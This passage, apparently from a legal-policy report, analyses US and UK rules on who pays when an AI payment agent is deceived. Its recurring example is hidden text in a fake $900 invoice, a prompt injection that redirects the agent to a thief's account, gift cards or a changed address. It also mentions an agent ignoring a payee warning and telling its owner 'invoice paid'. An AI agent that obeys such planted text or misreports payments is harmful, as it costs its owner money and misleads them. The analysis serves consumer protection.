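| June 10 | $2,700 | $2,700 | $900 | $1,400 |

If only the first invoice was fake, the reporting date barely affects how much the customer owes. Under the stolen-credentials reading, the customer would owe $0 or $50 even if they reported in June, because there were no later payments for a prompt report to prevent. Under the furnished-access reading, the customer owes $900 whatever the date. A prompt call still helps because it withdraws the agent's authority and protects the customer from further payments.

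These are upper limits. A bank that never gave the customer the required notice of the liability rules cannot charge the customer anything for an unauthorized transfer. State law or the account agreement can also set a lower limit. For debit cards, Benton notes that the card networks' policies often reduce the customer's share of the loss to zero.

### How long the bank can take

A customer can report the payment by telephone or in writing. The bank can ask for written confirmation of a telephone report within 10 business days, but it must start investigating without waiting for it. The bank normally has 10 business days to decide whether an error occurred. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024*, it can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account within the first 10 business days. Once it finds an error, it has one business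 day to correct it.

If the customer calls on April 13, the bank has until April 27 to reach a decision, or until May 28 if it returns the $900 provisionally. The customer may therefore get the money back within two weeks and lose it a month later if the bank concludes that the customer furnished access. If the report arrives after the 60 days, the bank no longer has to follow this timetable, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* still requires it to apply the liability limits before it makes the customer pay for an unauthorized transfer.

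The investigation may reveal little about the agent. A bank that has no agreement with the other company involved has to check the relevant information in its own records, such as the account's transaction history and the payee's location. Those records might show that the household has paid this supplier every month for two years, always to an account number other than the one used this time, but they will not contain the invoice. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a November banking conference discussed the same problem, noting that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The Act puts the burden of proving authorization on the bank, though it is hard to say what would count as proof.

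A bank cannot reject a claim just because the customer has paid the same payee before. In a 2019 case, the CFPB found that a financial institution had failed to investigate reasonably when it summarily denied disputes from consumers who had dealt with the same merchant before. A bank might deny a claim over a fake invoice for the same reason if the invoice copied a regular supplier's.

Customers can also claim an "incorrect transfer", which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error. That argument looks weak here, because the bank sent the right amount to the account number it was given.

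Companies other than the bank may also have these duties. Under Regulation E, a "financial institution" includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a payment app with a mobile wallet. An agent provider that issues its customers a wallet might qualify, and would then have to investigate errors itself. A provider that only stores the customer's existing bank password probably would not qualify.

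Consumers keep all of these rights when a payment is instant. The transfer may be final between the two banks, but the CFPB says that rules on finality between banks do not reduce a consumer's protection.

### Business accounts

Regulation E covers accounts that an individual holds primarily for personal, family or household purposes, regardless of what a particular payment is for. A plumber whose agent pays a supplier from a household checking account can use Regulation E, but generally not if the agent pays from a business account.

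Business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state and the District of Columbia have adopted in nearly identical form. According to Goodwin's alert in Mondaq, Article 4A also covers all wire transfers, including those sent by households. Gygi argues that Regulation E should still cover the parts of a consumer's wire payment process that are not themselves wire transfers. If a household's agent pays the $900 by wire, the customer may need that argument to get any consumer protection.

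Under Article 4A, a business can be bound by a payment it never authorized. The bank and the business agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the business. Under section 4A-202 of the Code, courts judge whether the procedure is reasonable by factors including the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, and what similar banks and customers use. A $900 payment to a supplier would not look unusual for most businesses, and an agent with the correct credentials would pass the security procedure.

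Section 4A-203 lets the business avoid the loss only if it can prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with its payments nor from someone who got in through a source it controlled. This protects a business if criminals break into the bank, but it does little for a plumber who gave an agent both the login and an email inbox that strangers can write to. The two readings of Regulation E hardly matter here, because the business probably bears the loss even if the fraudster initiated the payment.

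In the fake invoice, the supplier's name does not match the hidden account number. Under section 4A-207, the receiving bank can still rely on the number alone unless it knows about the mismatch, and it has no duty to check.

A federal appeals court applied this rule to a very similar fraud in *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025). Fraudsters posing as a steel supplier emailed new bank details to Studco, whose human staff then sent more than $550,000 to the wrong account. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account. A trial judge ordered the credit union that received the money to pay, but the appeals court reversed because the credit union did not actually know of the mismatch.

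The business has one more argument, against its own bank. It may not have to cover the payment if the owner of the numbered account had no right to the money. This doesn't apply if its bank proves that the business had notice that other banks might pay by number alone. Banks usually put that notice in the account agreement.

A business can do more to protect itself before a fraud than after it. Under Article 4A, it can agree in writing with its bank to limit the payment orders the bank will accept, for example by requiring the bank to phone the owner before paying a new account number. If the bank agrees but sends the $900 without calling, it cannot rely on the security procedure to hold the business responsible for the payment.

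## What do card chargebacks cover?

Card payments are easier to undo than bank transfers, because the merchant's bank has agreed in advance to return the money in certain cases. Suppose the hidden text in the $900 invoice leads the agent to enter the customer's credit card number on a payment page. The customer may get a refund even if the payment was authorized, since some card disputes depend only on what the merchant delivered.

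A chargeback is a procedure that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require banks to follow to determine which bank or merchant bears a loss. Federal law separately limits how much the issuer can make the customer pay. A customer who calls the issuer may invoke both sets of rules, which can lead to different results.

### How a chargeback moves the money

When the agent pays, the issuer sends the $900 through the network to the acquirer, which passes it to the merchant after deducting fees. The customer hasn't paid anything yet, and the charge appears as a debt on their next statement.

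Under the card networks' rules, a customer typically has 120 days to dispute a charge. Many issuers give a temporary credit while they investigate. The issuer also has to choose a reason for the dispute, and Visa groups these reasons into four categories: fraud, missing authorization from the issuer, processing errors such as a duplicate charge, and consumer disputes. Consumer disputes include goods that never arrived, goods that did not match their description, and refunds the merchant owed but never paid. The customer denies making the purchase in a fraud claim but can admit making it in a non-delivery claim.

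Once the issuer files the dispute, the acquirer has to return the $900, which it collects from the merchant, usually with a fee. Kaseedee Pilarz, who owns two fitness studios in Brooklyn, said in a 2023 Visa press release that losing a dispute meant losing the membership fee and paying a penalty. If the merchant has emptied its account and vanished, the acquirer bears the loss.

The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the evidence convinces the issuer, it may cancel the customer's temporary credit. If the banks still disagree after a further exchange, either can ask the network to decide, a step called arbitration. The losing bank also pays fees of several hundred dollars, so one side often has good reason to give up before a $900 dispute reaches arbitration.

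| Stage | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|
| The agent has paid, and the customer has not yet paid the card bill | The issuer, which has lent the customer $900 |
| The customer pays the bill | The customer |
| The issuer gives a temporary credit | The issuer |
| The chargeback goes through | The merchant, or the acquirer if the merchant has disappeared |
| The issuer accepts the merchant's reply | The customer, if the law lets the issuer restore the charge; otherwise the issuer |
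| The network rules on the dispute | The merchant's side or the issuer's side, whichever loses, plus fees |

### What federal law adds

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, the CFPB rule that implements it, give credit card holders three relevant rights. Debit cards fall under Regulation E, although the chargeback procedure is similar.

One right limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and online the limit is often zero. Under the official commentary on Regulation Z, a cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders goods using only the card number and other details printed on the card. Visa has a separate zero-liability rule for its issuers. To hold the cardholder liable, the issuer must prove that the use was authorized or that the conditions for charging up to $50 are met.

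The $50 limit applies to business credit cards too, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms with the issuer. A plumber who works alone therefore has more protection with a business credit card than with a business bank account.

But the limit applies only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Two examples in the commentary support opposite conclusions about a manipulated agent. In the first, as under Regulation E, a cardholder is liable if a relative or co-worker who borrowed the card overspends. In the second, the use is unauthorized if someone obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud. This is broader than Regulation E, which requires the fraudster to have obtained the access device. It gives the customer a better argument that the invoice fraudster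 made the payment, though a court would still have to agree that tricking an agent counts as initiating the charge.

Apparent authority is the main obstacle. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card, and the pilot charged about $89,000 for flights the company said it had not approved. A federal appeals court held the company responsible because it had voluntarily handed over the card, which gave fuel sellers reason to think the pilot could use it. The court distinguished this from a card obtained through theft, loss or fraud. A customer who gives an AI agent a card number has also handed it over voluntarily.

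A cardholder's failure to read statements can also create apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant fraudulently obtained a card on an employer's account and used it for months. The court held that the employer could be liable for charges made after it had a reasonable chance to examine the first statements. This matters for people who let an agent handle their bills and stop looking at them.

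The customer can also dispute billing errors, which include unauthorized charges and goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, but not the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The customer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the customer can withhold the $900, and the issuer cannot try to collect it or report it as overdue. These rights cover consumer credit, so they do not apply to the plumber's business card.

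A consumer can withhold payment from the card issuer over most claims against the merchant. The consumer must first try in good faith to resolve the problem with the merchant. Normally the purchase must also exceed $50 and take place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online sale took place, and the answer can be disputed. The consumer can withhold only the part of the purchase price they still owe, so a household that pays its card bill automatically may have nothing left to withhold.

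The customer keeps these rights even if the chargeback fails. If the merchant wins under the card network's rules but the charge was legally unauthorized, the issuer still cannot make the customer pay more than $50 and must bear the rest of the loss.

### How authentication shifts fraud losses to the issuer

When someone uses a stolen card number online, the merchant normally bears the loss. The merchant can shift that risk by using 3-D Secure, a system in which the card issuer checks who is paying. According to the US law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer's server checks as many as 150 pieces of information, such as the device, its location and the shopper's behavior. It then either approves the shopper without asking them to do anything or requests further proof, such as a code sent by text message.

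If the issuer authenticates the shopper and the customer later reports fraud, the issuer generally cannot charge the payment back to the merchant as fraud. Card companies call this the liability shift. The merchant can still face a chargeback for non-delivery, because authenticating the shopper does not show that the merchant sent anything.

Agents often fail these checks. An agent running in a data center has an unusual internet address and no typing rhythm, and it usually cannot receive the text message, so the purchase times out. A merchant that skips the check to avoid losing the sale keeps the fraud risk.

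Card networks also distinguish payments that the cardholder makes, in person or online, from those that a merchant initiates with permission given earlier, such as a monthly subscription. As FBT Gibbons points out, an agent's purchase fits neither category, because the cardholder is absent and the merchant may never have dealt with them before. Some merchants can adapt procedures designed for repeat payments or corporate purchasing, but the firm reports that issuers vary in how willing they are to approve such payments.

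Authentication does not change the $50 limit, but it may affect how hard the issuer fights a claim. An issuer that has authenticated the payment and would bear the loss itself has a reason to argue that the agent had authority, whereas refunding the customer costs it little if the merchant would bear the loss.

### If a sham merchant takes the money

Suppose the fraudster runs the payment page, collects $900 and sends nothing. The customer can report fraud, but the issuer may reply that the agent had permission to pay invoices. The argument for apparent authority is weaker here than in the fuel card case, because apparent authority depends on what the seller reasonably believed. A seller who tricked the agent can hardly claim it believed the customer wanted the payment.

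A claim for non-delivery doesn't depend on whether the payment was authorized. The merchant has to show that it delivered something, and the liability shift gives it no defense. For a consumer card, non-delivery is also a billing error under Regulation Z. If a regular supplier did deliver the parts described in the fake invoice, the customer may have to explain that a different business took the money. The fraudster could also submit a false delivery record, or even post a cheap parcel to get a real record.

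Even so, the customer has a good chance of recovering the full $900, and if the fraudster has vanished, the acquirer probably bears the loss. If the same trick had produced a bank transfer from a household account, the customer could lose all $900 under the furnished-access reading of Regulation E.

A fraudster who understands chargebacks would avoid being the merchant. They could instead use the hidden text to instruct the agent to buy $900 of gift cards from a well-known shop and send the codes to the supplier's "new" email address. The shop would be an honest merchant that delivered what the agent ordered.

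### If an honest merchant delivers the goods

The customer has a much weaker case against an honest shop. Suppose a household asks its agent to buy a good dishwasher for under $1,000, and the agent chooses a poor $900 model because of a planted review. The shop had nothing to do with the review and delivers the dishwasher on time.

A fraud claim would probably fail, because the customer told the agent to buy a dishwasher and the shop had no reason to doubt the order. A consumer dispute does not fit well either, since the machine arrived and matches the shop's description. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* argues more generally that card companies did not design their reason codes for purchases that are authorized, correctly fulfilled and still disputed. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services to merchants, but the card companies' published dispute categories support its point.

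According to *the chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, none of the published evidence categories covers whether the agent bought what the customer intended. A dispute file could include the order and proof of delivery but not the customer's request to the agent.

The customer's best remedy is the shop's return policy. If the shop takes the dishwasher back but doesn't pay the refund it owes, the customer can file a chargeback for that amount. Returning the dishwasher also avoids making the shop bear the loss from a deception it did not commit. In a chargeback, the shop could lose the machine, the $900 and a fee.

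Gift card purchases are harder to reverse because shops seldom take back used cards. The customer received no benefit, but the purchase is unauthorized only if the agent also lacked apparent authority, and the shop received an ordinary order with a valid payment card. The same problem arises when hidden text changes a delivery address, as it sometimes did in the StakeBench tests. The shop can prove delivery to the address in the order, even though the customer never received the goods. The customer's main argument is again that the fraudster initiated the charge through fraud. No court has ruled on manipulated agents, so it is unclear whether this argument would work against an honest seller.

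### If no network has registered the agent

The card networks are building ways to register agents and mark their purchases. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes payment tokens, which are substitute card numbers, each tied to a specific agent. It also describes separate identifiers for agents' purchases, which would let banks apply different risk rules to them. But an agent can type the customer's real card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the issuer may then be unable to tell that an agent was involved.

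JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe, a payment processor, completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, though merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

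If an unregistered agent's payment goes through, the usual chargeback categories apply. The customer can still recover the $900 from a sham merchant that delivered nothing, but will have trouble recovering it from an honest one. Regulation Z does not require that a network recognize the agent, so its protections do not depend on registration either.

Registration may matter more for evidence. A merchant can answer a fraud claim under Compelling Evidence 3.0, a program that, according to Visa, identifies cardholders who took part in an online purchase they now call fraudulent. The merchant points to earlier purchases that the customer never disputed and that share details with the new one, such as the device or internet address. A purchase made by an agent in the customer's own browser would share those details, so a shop the customer has used before could make a manipulated purchase look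 like one the customer made and regretted. A sham merchant that has never sold the customer anything could not use this defense.

The customer should also describe the dispute accurately. Someone who tells the issuer "I never used this shop" may lose credibility when the records show that their own computer placed the order.

### Visa's rule on responsibility for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on April 18, 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules now require identity verification and a designated token for these payments.

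TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed*, written after Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". According to the newsletter, the rules also require defined payment instructions, the cardholder's acknowledgment of responsibility, and retention of order confirmations for 120 days. Visa usually revises its rulebook in April and October, so the wording may have changed since.

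Even if Visa's rules count an agent's payment as the cardholder's own, they cannot make the customer pay more than $50 for a charge that is legally unauthorized. The rules govern the financial institutions in Visa's system, and cardholders are not parties to them. An issuer can put similar terms into its agreement with the customer, but under the Truth in Lending Act that agreement can lower the customer's liability for unauthorized use, not raise it.

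The rule is more likely to affect whether the charge counts as unauthorized. An issuer could use a signed acknowledgment to show that the customer gave the agent actual authority. The customer could reply that accepting responsibility for the agent's purchases did not give a stranger permission to redirect them. The acknowledgment would help the issuer more if the agent bought the wrong dishwasher than if it paid a thief.

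The rule could also leave issuers with the loss. If a court found that the fraudster initiated the $900 charge, but Visa's procedure treated it as the cardholder's own, the issuer would have to refund the customer and might not be able to recover the money through a fraud chargeback.

TinyFish found no separate dispute code for agents at either Visa or Mastercard. If a customer denies making an online purchase, the issuer still uses the existing fraud category. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, writes in *agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of losses among merchants, issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved, except in straightforward fraud.

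### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard deals with them through products such as Agent Pay, which uses tokens designed for agents. So lawyers have to work out how Mastercard would treat a payment an agent was tricked into making from its older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes.

Mastercard also wants agents to buy for businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorizes an agent to buy services for an advertising campaign. The $50 limit would apply if the shop paid with a credit card, but the shop would not have a consumer's billing-error rights.

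American Express introduced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026 to cover agents' errors. It could fill an important gap, because an agent's mistake is often authorized and therefore outside the statutory limit. Whether it covers the $900 invoice depends on what counts as an error. To the customer, paying a thief is clearly an error, but American Express could classify it as fraud by an outsider or argue that the agent correctly followed the text it received. If the protection excludes fraud and the issuer also rejects a fraud claim because the agent had authority, the customer could be left with the loss. Stating explicitly that errors include manipulation would prevent this.

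American Express is well placed to make such a promise. It issues many of its own cards, runs the network and often deals directly with merchants, so it can see more of a disputed purchase than a bank that only issues cards.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is available to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card.

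The customer adds a card once. Before each purchase, the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The approval creates a record of what the customer allowed. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiration date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

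The token makes it much harder for hidden text to extract the customer's real card number, but the agent can still propose a payment to the wrong merchant. The customer might notice this at the approval step and stop the payment. But when the payment is for a $900 invoice from a familiar supplier, the description and total are what the customer expects, and a customer who checks only those may approve it.

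Approval also changes the legal position. A customer who approves the purchase with a fingerprint has used the card personally, so a fraud claim would be difficult. The customer would resemble Mrs Philipp, except that a card customer can still claim non-delivery if the merchant is a sham. If the merchant is honest, the approval would be strong evidence that the customer agreed to buy exactly what arrived.

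Refunds come from the merchant or through the card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that merchants control returns and customer service, and that customers keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", such as defective items. OpenAI has separate terms for the wallet. Its general service terms make users liable for transactions their dots carry out, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Those general terms are a contract between OpenAI and the user, so they do not remove the user's statutory rights against the card issuer.

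OpenAI expects customers eventually to let their agents make purchases on their own, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Its agreement with Visa already allows for this. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements for purchases that customers would not check every time, and possibly for business invoices later. A $1,000 cap would let the $900 payment through. A list of permitted merchants could block the sham merchant but would not stop the agent from buying gift cards at a shop on the list.

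## Do UK rules refund a customer whose agent was deceived?

Suppose a British customer's agent is tricked into sending £900 from a UK bank account. The customer might get a refund under either of two sets of rules. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorize. A separate scheme, in force since October 2024, requires banks to reimburse many victims of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone deceives the victim into paying.

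A customer whose agent was tricked into sending money could be refused a refund under both the UK rules for unauthorized payments and those for authorized payments made because of a scam. The bank can argue that the customer authorized the payment by letting the agent pay invoices, and also that nobody deceived the customer. RUSI places such payments in a "regulatory grey area".

### When the bank must refund an unauthorized payment

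Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, and must do so in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank.

If the customer did not consent, regulation 76 requires the bank to refund the full amount by the end of the business day after it learns of the unauthorized payment. The bank can take longer only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and makes a formal report. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay after discovering the payment, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

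Regulation 75 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. When an agent makes the payment, that record may be the bank's only evidence that the customer authorized it.

The customer's share of the loss is usually small. Regulation 77 lets the bank charge up to £35 if the loss came from a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, such as a card. The bank cannot charge this if the customer could not have detected the problem before the payment. But the customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they broke certain duties deliberately or through gross negligence. Those duties include taking reasonable steps to keep login details safe and following the bank's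 terms, provided the terms are objective and proportionate.

Households, charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet) always have these protections. A larger business can agree with its bank to drop the rules on proof and on the customer's share of the loss.

### Did the customer consent to this payment?

The bank argues that a £900 invoice payment is part of a series the customer consented to in advance, by giving the agent the login and telling it to pay any invoice under £1,000. On this argument, the bank does not have to show that anyone consented on the day.

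Some decisions on complaints about shared cards favor the bank. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* cites a decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free complaints body, as showing that a customer who gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may have authorized that person's payments. But Coyle adds that the Ombudsman often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud rather than genuine consent.

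The customer's best reply is that permission to pay suppliers covers only payments to suppliers. The thief was not a supplier, so the payment fell outside the series even though the amount was within the limit. Mrs Philipp approved the transfers to the Emirates herself, whereas this customer never saw the thief's account number. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who gets paid. Ashfords similarly asks whether the agent acted "within the substance of the authority it was given", not just whether the payment passed the system's controls.

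The strength of a customer's case depends on what they told the agent. A customer who listed five suppliers and their account numbers has a strong case, while one who wrote "pay anything under £1,000" has a weaker one because that instruction left the agent to deal with new account numbers.

Regulation 67 defines consent by what the payer agreed to, and it makes no exception for a bank that reasonably believed the order was genuine, even if the bank never saw the customer's instructions to the agent. A court could still apply the doctrine of apparent authority from the general law of agency, which would help the bank.

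Lawyers have not settled this question. Malcolm Dowden, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), argues that one must work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* includes attackers causing agents to make "unauthorised payments" in a list of risks, where the phrase may only mean unwanted payments. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked in a July 2026 speech whether an AI agent is really a tool, with its user fully liable for everything it does. If courts took that view, the customer could no longer argue that the agent had exceeded its authority.

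The customer has a further argument if the agent pays through a payment initiation provider, a regulated company that sends payment orders from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. Regulation 69 forbids such a provider from changing the payee the customer gave it. If the agent provider is also the payment initiation provider, the customer can argue that its software broke this rule by replacing the supplier with the thief. The customer's bank must still make the refund, but can then claim the money from the provider if the provider is liable.

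If the agent is separate software that passed the thief's account number to the provider, the provider did not change it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it is unsettled who "initiated" a payment when an agent acts autonomously, but it expects payment initiation providers to remain responsible for their own systems.

### How did the agent pass the bank's security check?

UK banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. As Freshfields (2026) explains, this requires at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, regulation 100 also requires the bank to link the check to a specific amount and payee, so a code generated for £900 to the supplier should not work for £900 to somebody else.

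An agent therefore cannot easily pay a new account without involving its owner. If it does, who bears the loss may depend on how it was able to make the payment.

If the bank sent a prompt to the owner's phone showing the new account, and the owner approved it, then the owner consented to the payment and is a deceived customer. The scam reimbursement scheme is then the better basis for a claim.

The agent may instead have completed the check itself, for example because it could read the owner's text messages. The bank can then show that it authenticated the payment, and it may accuse the owner of gross negligence for giving software both proofs of identity, though the Regulations require it to support that accusation with evidence. Gross negligence would be hard to prove if the bank offered a way to connect agents, but easier if its terms clearly prohibited sharing the login.

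Such a prohibition can also hurt a customer who argues that there was no valid consent because an order from forbidden software did not follow the agreed procedure. Making that argument amounts to admitting that the customer broke the bank's terms. If the customer did so knowingly, the bank can refuse the refund without proving carelessness.

If the Regulations required strong authentication and the bank didn't ask for it, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment, however careless they were, unless they acted fraudulently. Some payments are exempt from strong authentication, including small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted, but a £900 transfer to a new account would fit neither exemption.

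Careless customers also get more protection when their agents shop online. Under regulation 77, customers aren't liable for unauthorized payments connected with most distance contracts, including ordinary online purchases, unless they acted fraudulently. Payment of a fake invoice may not qualify, because the customer has no contract with the thief.

### How the scam reimbursement scheme works

The scheme covers "consumers", its term for individuals, microenterprises and eligible charities (Frontier Economics, 2026). A plumber who works alone therefore qualifies, even when paying from a business account.

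The payment must go by Faster Payments, the system behind most online bank transfers, or by CHAPS, which people often use to buy houses. It must also go to another UK account, so Mrs Philipp's transfers to the Emirates would not qualify today. The scheme does not cover card payments.

Banks have to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set the maximum at £415,000 in 2023. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) proposed lowering it to £85,000, the deposit protection limit at the time, and the regulator confirmed the change shortly before the scheme began. According to Banking Exchange, the lower maximum still covers more than 99% of claims by number, and banks can choose to pay more.

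The customer's bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer is vulnerable. *APP scam reimbursement* (Yurday, 2026), an October guide for consumers, still lists the £85,000 reimbursement limit and the £100 excess as current. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement, according to the consumer site Money Guide. The customer usually has 13 months from the payment to claim, and the bank normally has five business days to pay. In complex cases the limit is 35 business days, which *Romance fraud, online scams and cyber fraud* (2024), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives as 35 days.

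A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The PSR limited gross negligence to breaches of four duties: paying attention to warnings, reporting the scam promptly, answering the bank's questions, and agreeing to a police report when asked. The customer must have shown what Linklaters describes as "a significant degree of carelessness". Vulnerable customers can get a refund even if they don't meet these standards.

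### Did the fraudster deceive a consumer?

Under the scheme, an APP scam requires someone to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to an unintended recipient, according to RUSI. The agent's owner did not intend to pay the thief, so the open question is whether the thief deceived a consumer or only software.

A small company has a good argument for a refund. The scheme counts a company as a "consumer" if it is small enough, and a fraudster can deceive a company only by deceiving whoever acts for it. If the company's bookkeeper had fallen for the fake invoice, the bank could hardly refuse a refund on the ground that only the bookkeeper was deceived. The company can argue that the agent was doing the bookkeeper's job, so the bank should treat the fraud the same way.

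The scheme's purpose supports this. Making the receiving bank pay half the refund gives it a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts, and a fraudster's account does the same harm whether the fraudster lied to a person or an agent.

The bank can reply that the law has long attributed employees' acts and beliefs to their employers, but has no settled practice of doing so for software. The argument is also weaker for a household, because the consumer is a human being who could have been deceived directly, and in this case nobody did that. If the householder later reads the agent's message "invoice paid" and believes it, they have been misled, but only after the money has gone.

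The duty to pay attention to warnings also fits agents badly. Confirmation of Payee checks whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. If the agent enters the supplier's name with the thief's account number, it may get a warning and continue anyway. It is unclear whether the customer has then ignored the warning. If the agent's carelessness counts as the customer's, a customer could lose the refund over a message they never saw. If it doesn't, customers would have little reason to choose careful agents. Coyle observes more generally that the concepts of deception, reasonable care and gross negligence are "calibrated to human behaviour".

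A customer could also argue that the bank's two arguments are inconsistent. On this view, the bank must either treat both the agent's decision to pay and the trick played on the agent as the customer's own, or treat neither that way, in which case the customer did not authorize the payment. The bank can answer that it relies on the consent the customer personally gave in advance, so it does not need to treat the agent's decision as the customer's.

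That answer works only if the advance consent covered payments to an unknown account. A household that wanted its agent to pay known suppliers therefore seems to have a stronger case that the payment was unauthorized than that it was APP fraud. A small company that gave its agent broad discretion may do better under the scam scheme.

### What happens to the £900

| Classification of the payment | Customer gets back | Who bears the loss |
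|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | £900 | The customer's bank, unless a payment initiation provider is liable |
| APP fraud, with the full excess | £800 | Each bank pays £400, and the customer loses £100 |
| Neither | £0 | The customer |

The refund for an unauthorized payment falls to £865 if the £35 charge applies, and to nothing if the bank proves gross negligence and no exception protects the customer. Under the scam scheme, a customer gets the full £900 if the bank waives the excess or the customer is vulnerable.

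Refunds for scams and for unauthorized payments differ more when the payment is very small or very large. If the agent pays a fake invoice for £90, the £100 excess can reduce the scam reimbursement to zero, but the bank would owe the full £90 if the payment were treated as unauthorized. Fraudsters who know that agents have low spending limits may well send invoices of that size. If a charity's agent sends £120,000, the scam scheme guarantees no more than £85,000, but the refund for an unauthorized payment has no cap.

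A customer can make both claims at once and go to the Ombudsman if the bank rejects them. Coyle notes that even if both claims fail, a bank must make reasonable efforts to recover a payment misdirected by an error in the account details. Little can be recovered if the fraudster has already moved the money.

### What the Treasury and the regulators are considering

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, acknowledges that the Regulations predate the development of AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use in payments. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the rules, including those on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments, should adapt to payments by agents, but it does not propose an answer.

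Other parts of the consultation could affect the £900 too. The government has committed to start revoking the strong customer authentication rules in the Regulations, so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, can write more flexible ones. Flexible rules could let agents pay without a prompt each time, but they could also weaken a customer's protection. Regulation 77 makes the bank bear even a careless customer's loss in some cases, including when the bank skipped a check that regulation 100 required. The FCA's replacement rules would need to keep the bank liable when it skips a required check.

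The Treasury also intends to create a right of access to bank accounts for recurring payments of varying amounts. This right could require a bank to let a payment initiation provider set up a mandate for a series of payments that the provider will initiate. If the mandate named the permitted payees, it would be much easier to tell whether the customer had consented to pay the thief.

The consultation closed on October 6, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, The Payments Association expected the government's response in the last quarter of 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons had already called for new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability, covering errors and hallucinations as well as fraud. Ashfords, another law firm, had warned that customers would not trust agents if they bore the risk of every technically permitted payment, and that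 providers might find agents uneconomic if they had to pay for every unexpected one.

In a separate plan for AI in financial services, also published in July, the Treasury gave "high" priority to a trust framework for agents' payments, with clear accountability and ways to resolve disputes. Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislating.

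The FCA has moved in the same direction but has not decided who pays. In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the regulator would consider whether payment rules needed to change for agents. By October, it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the FCA and three other regulators, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

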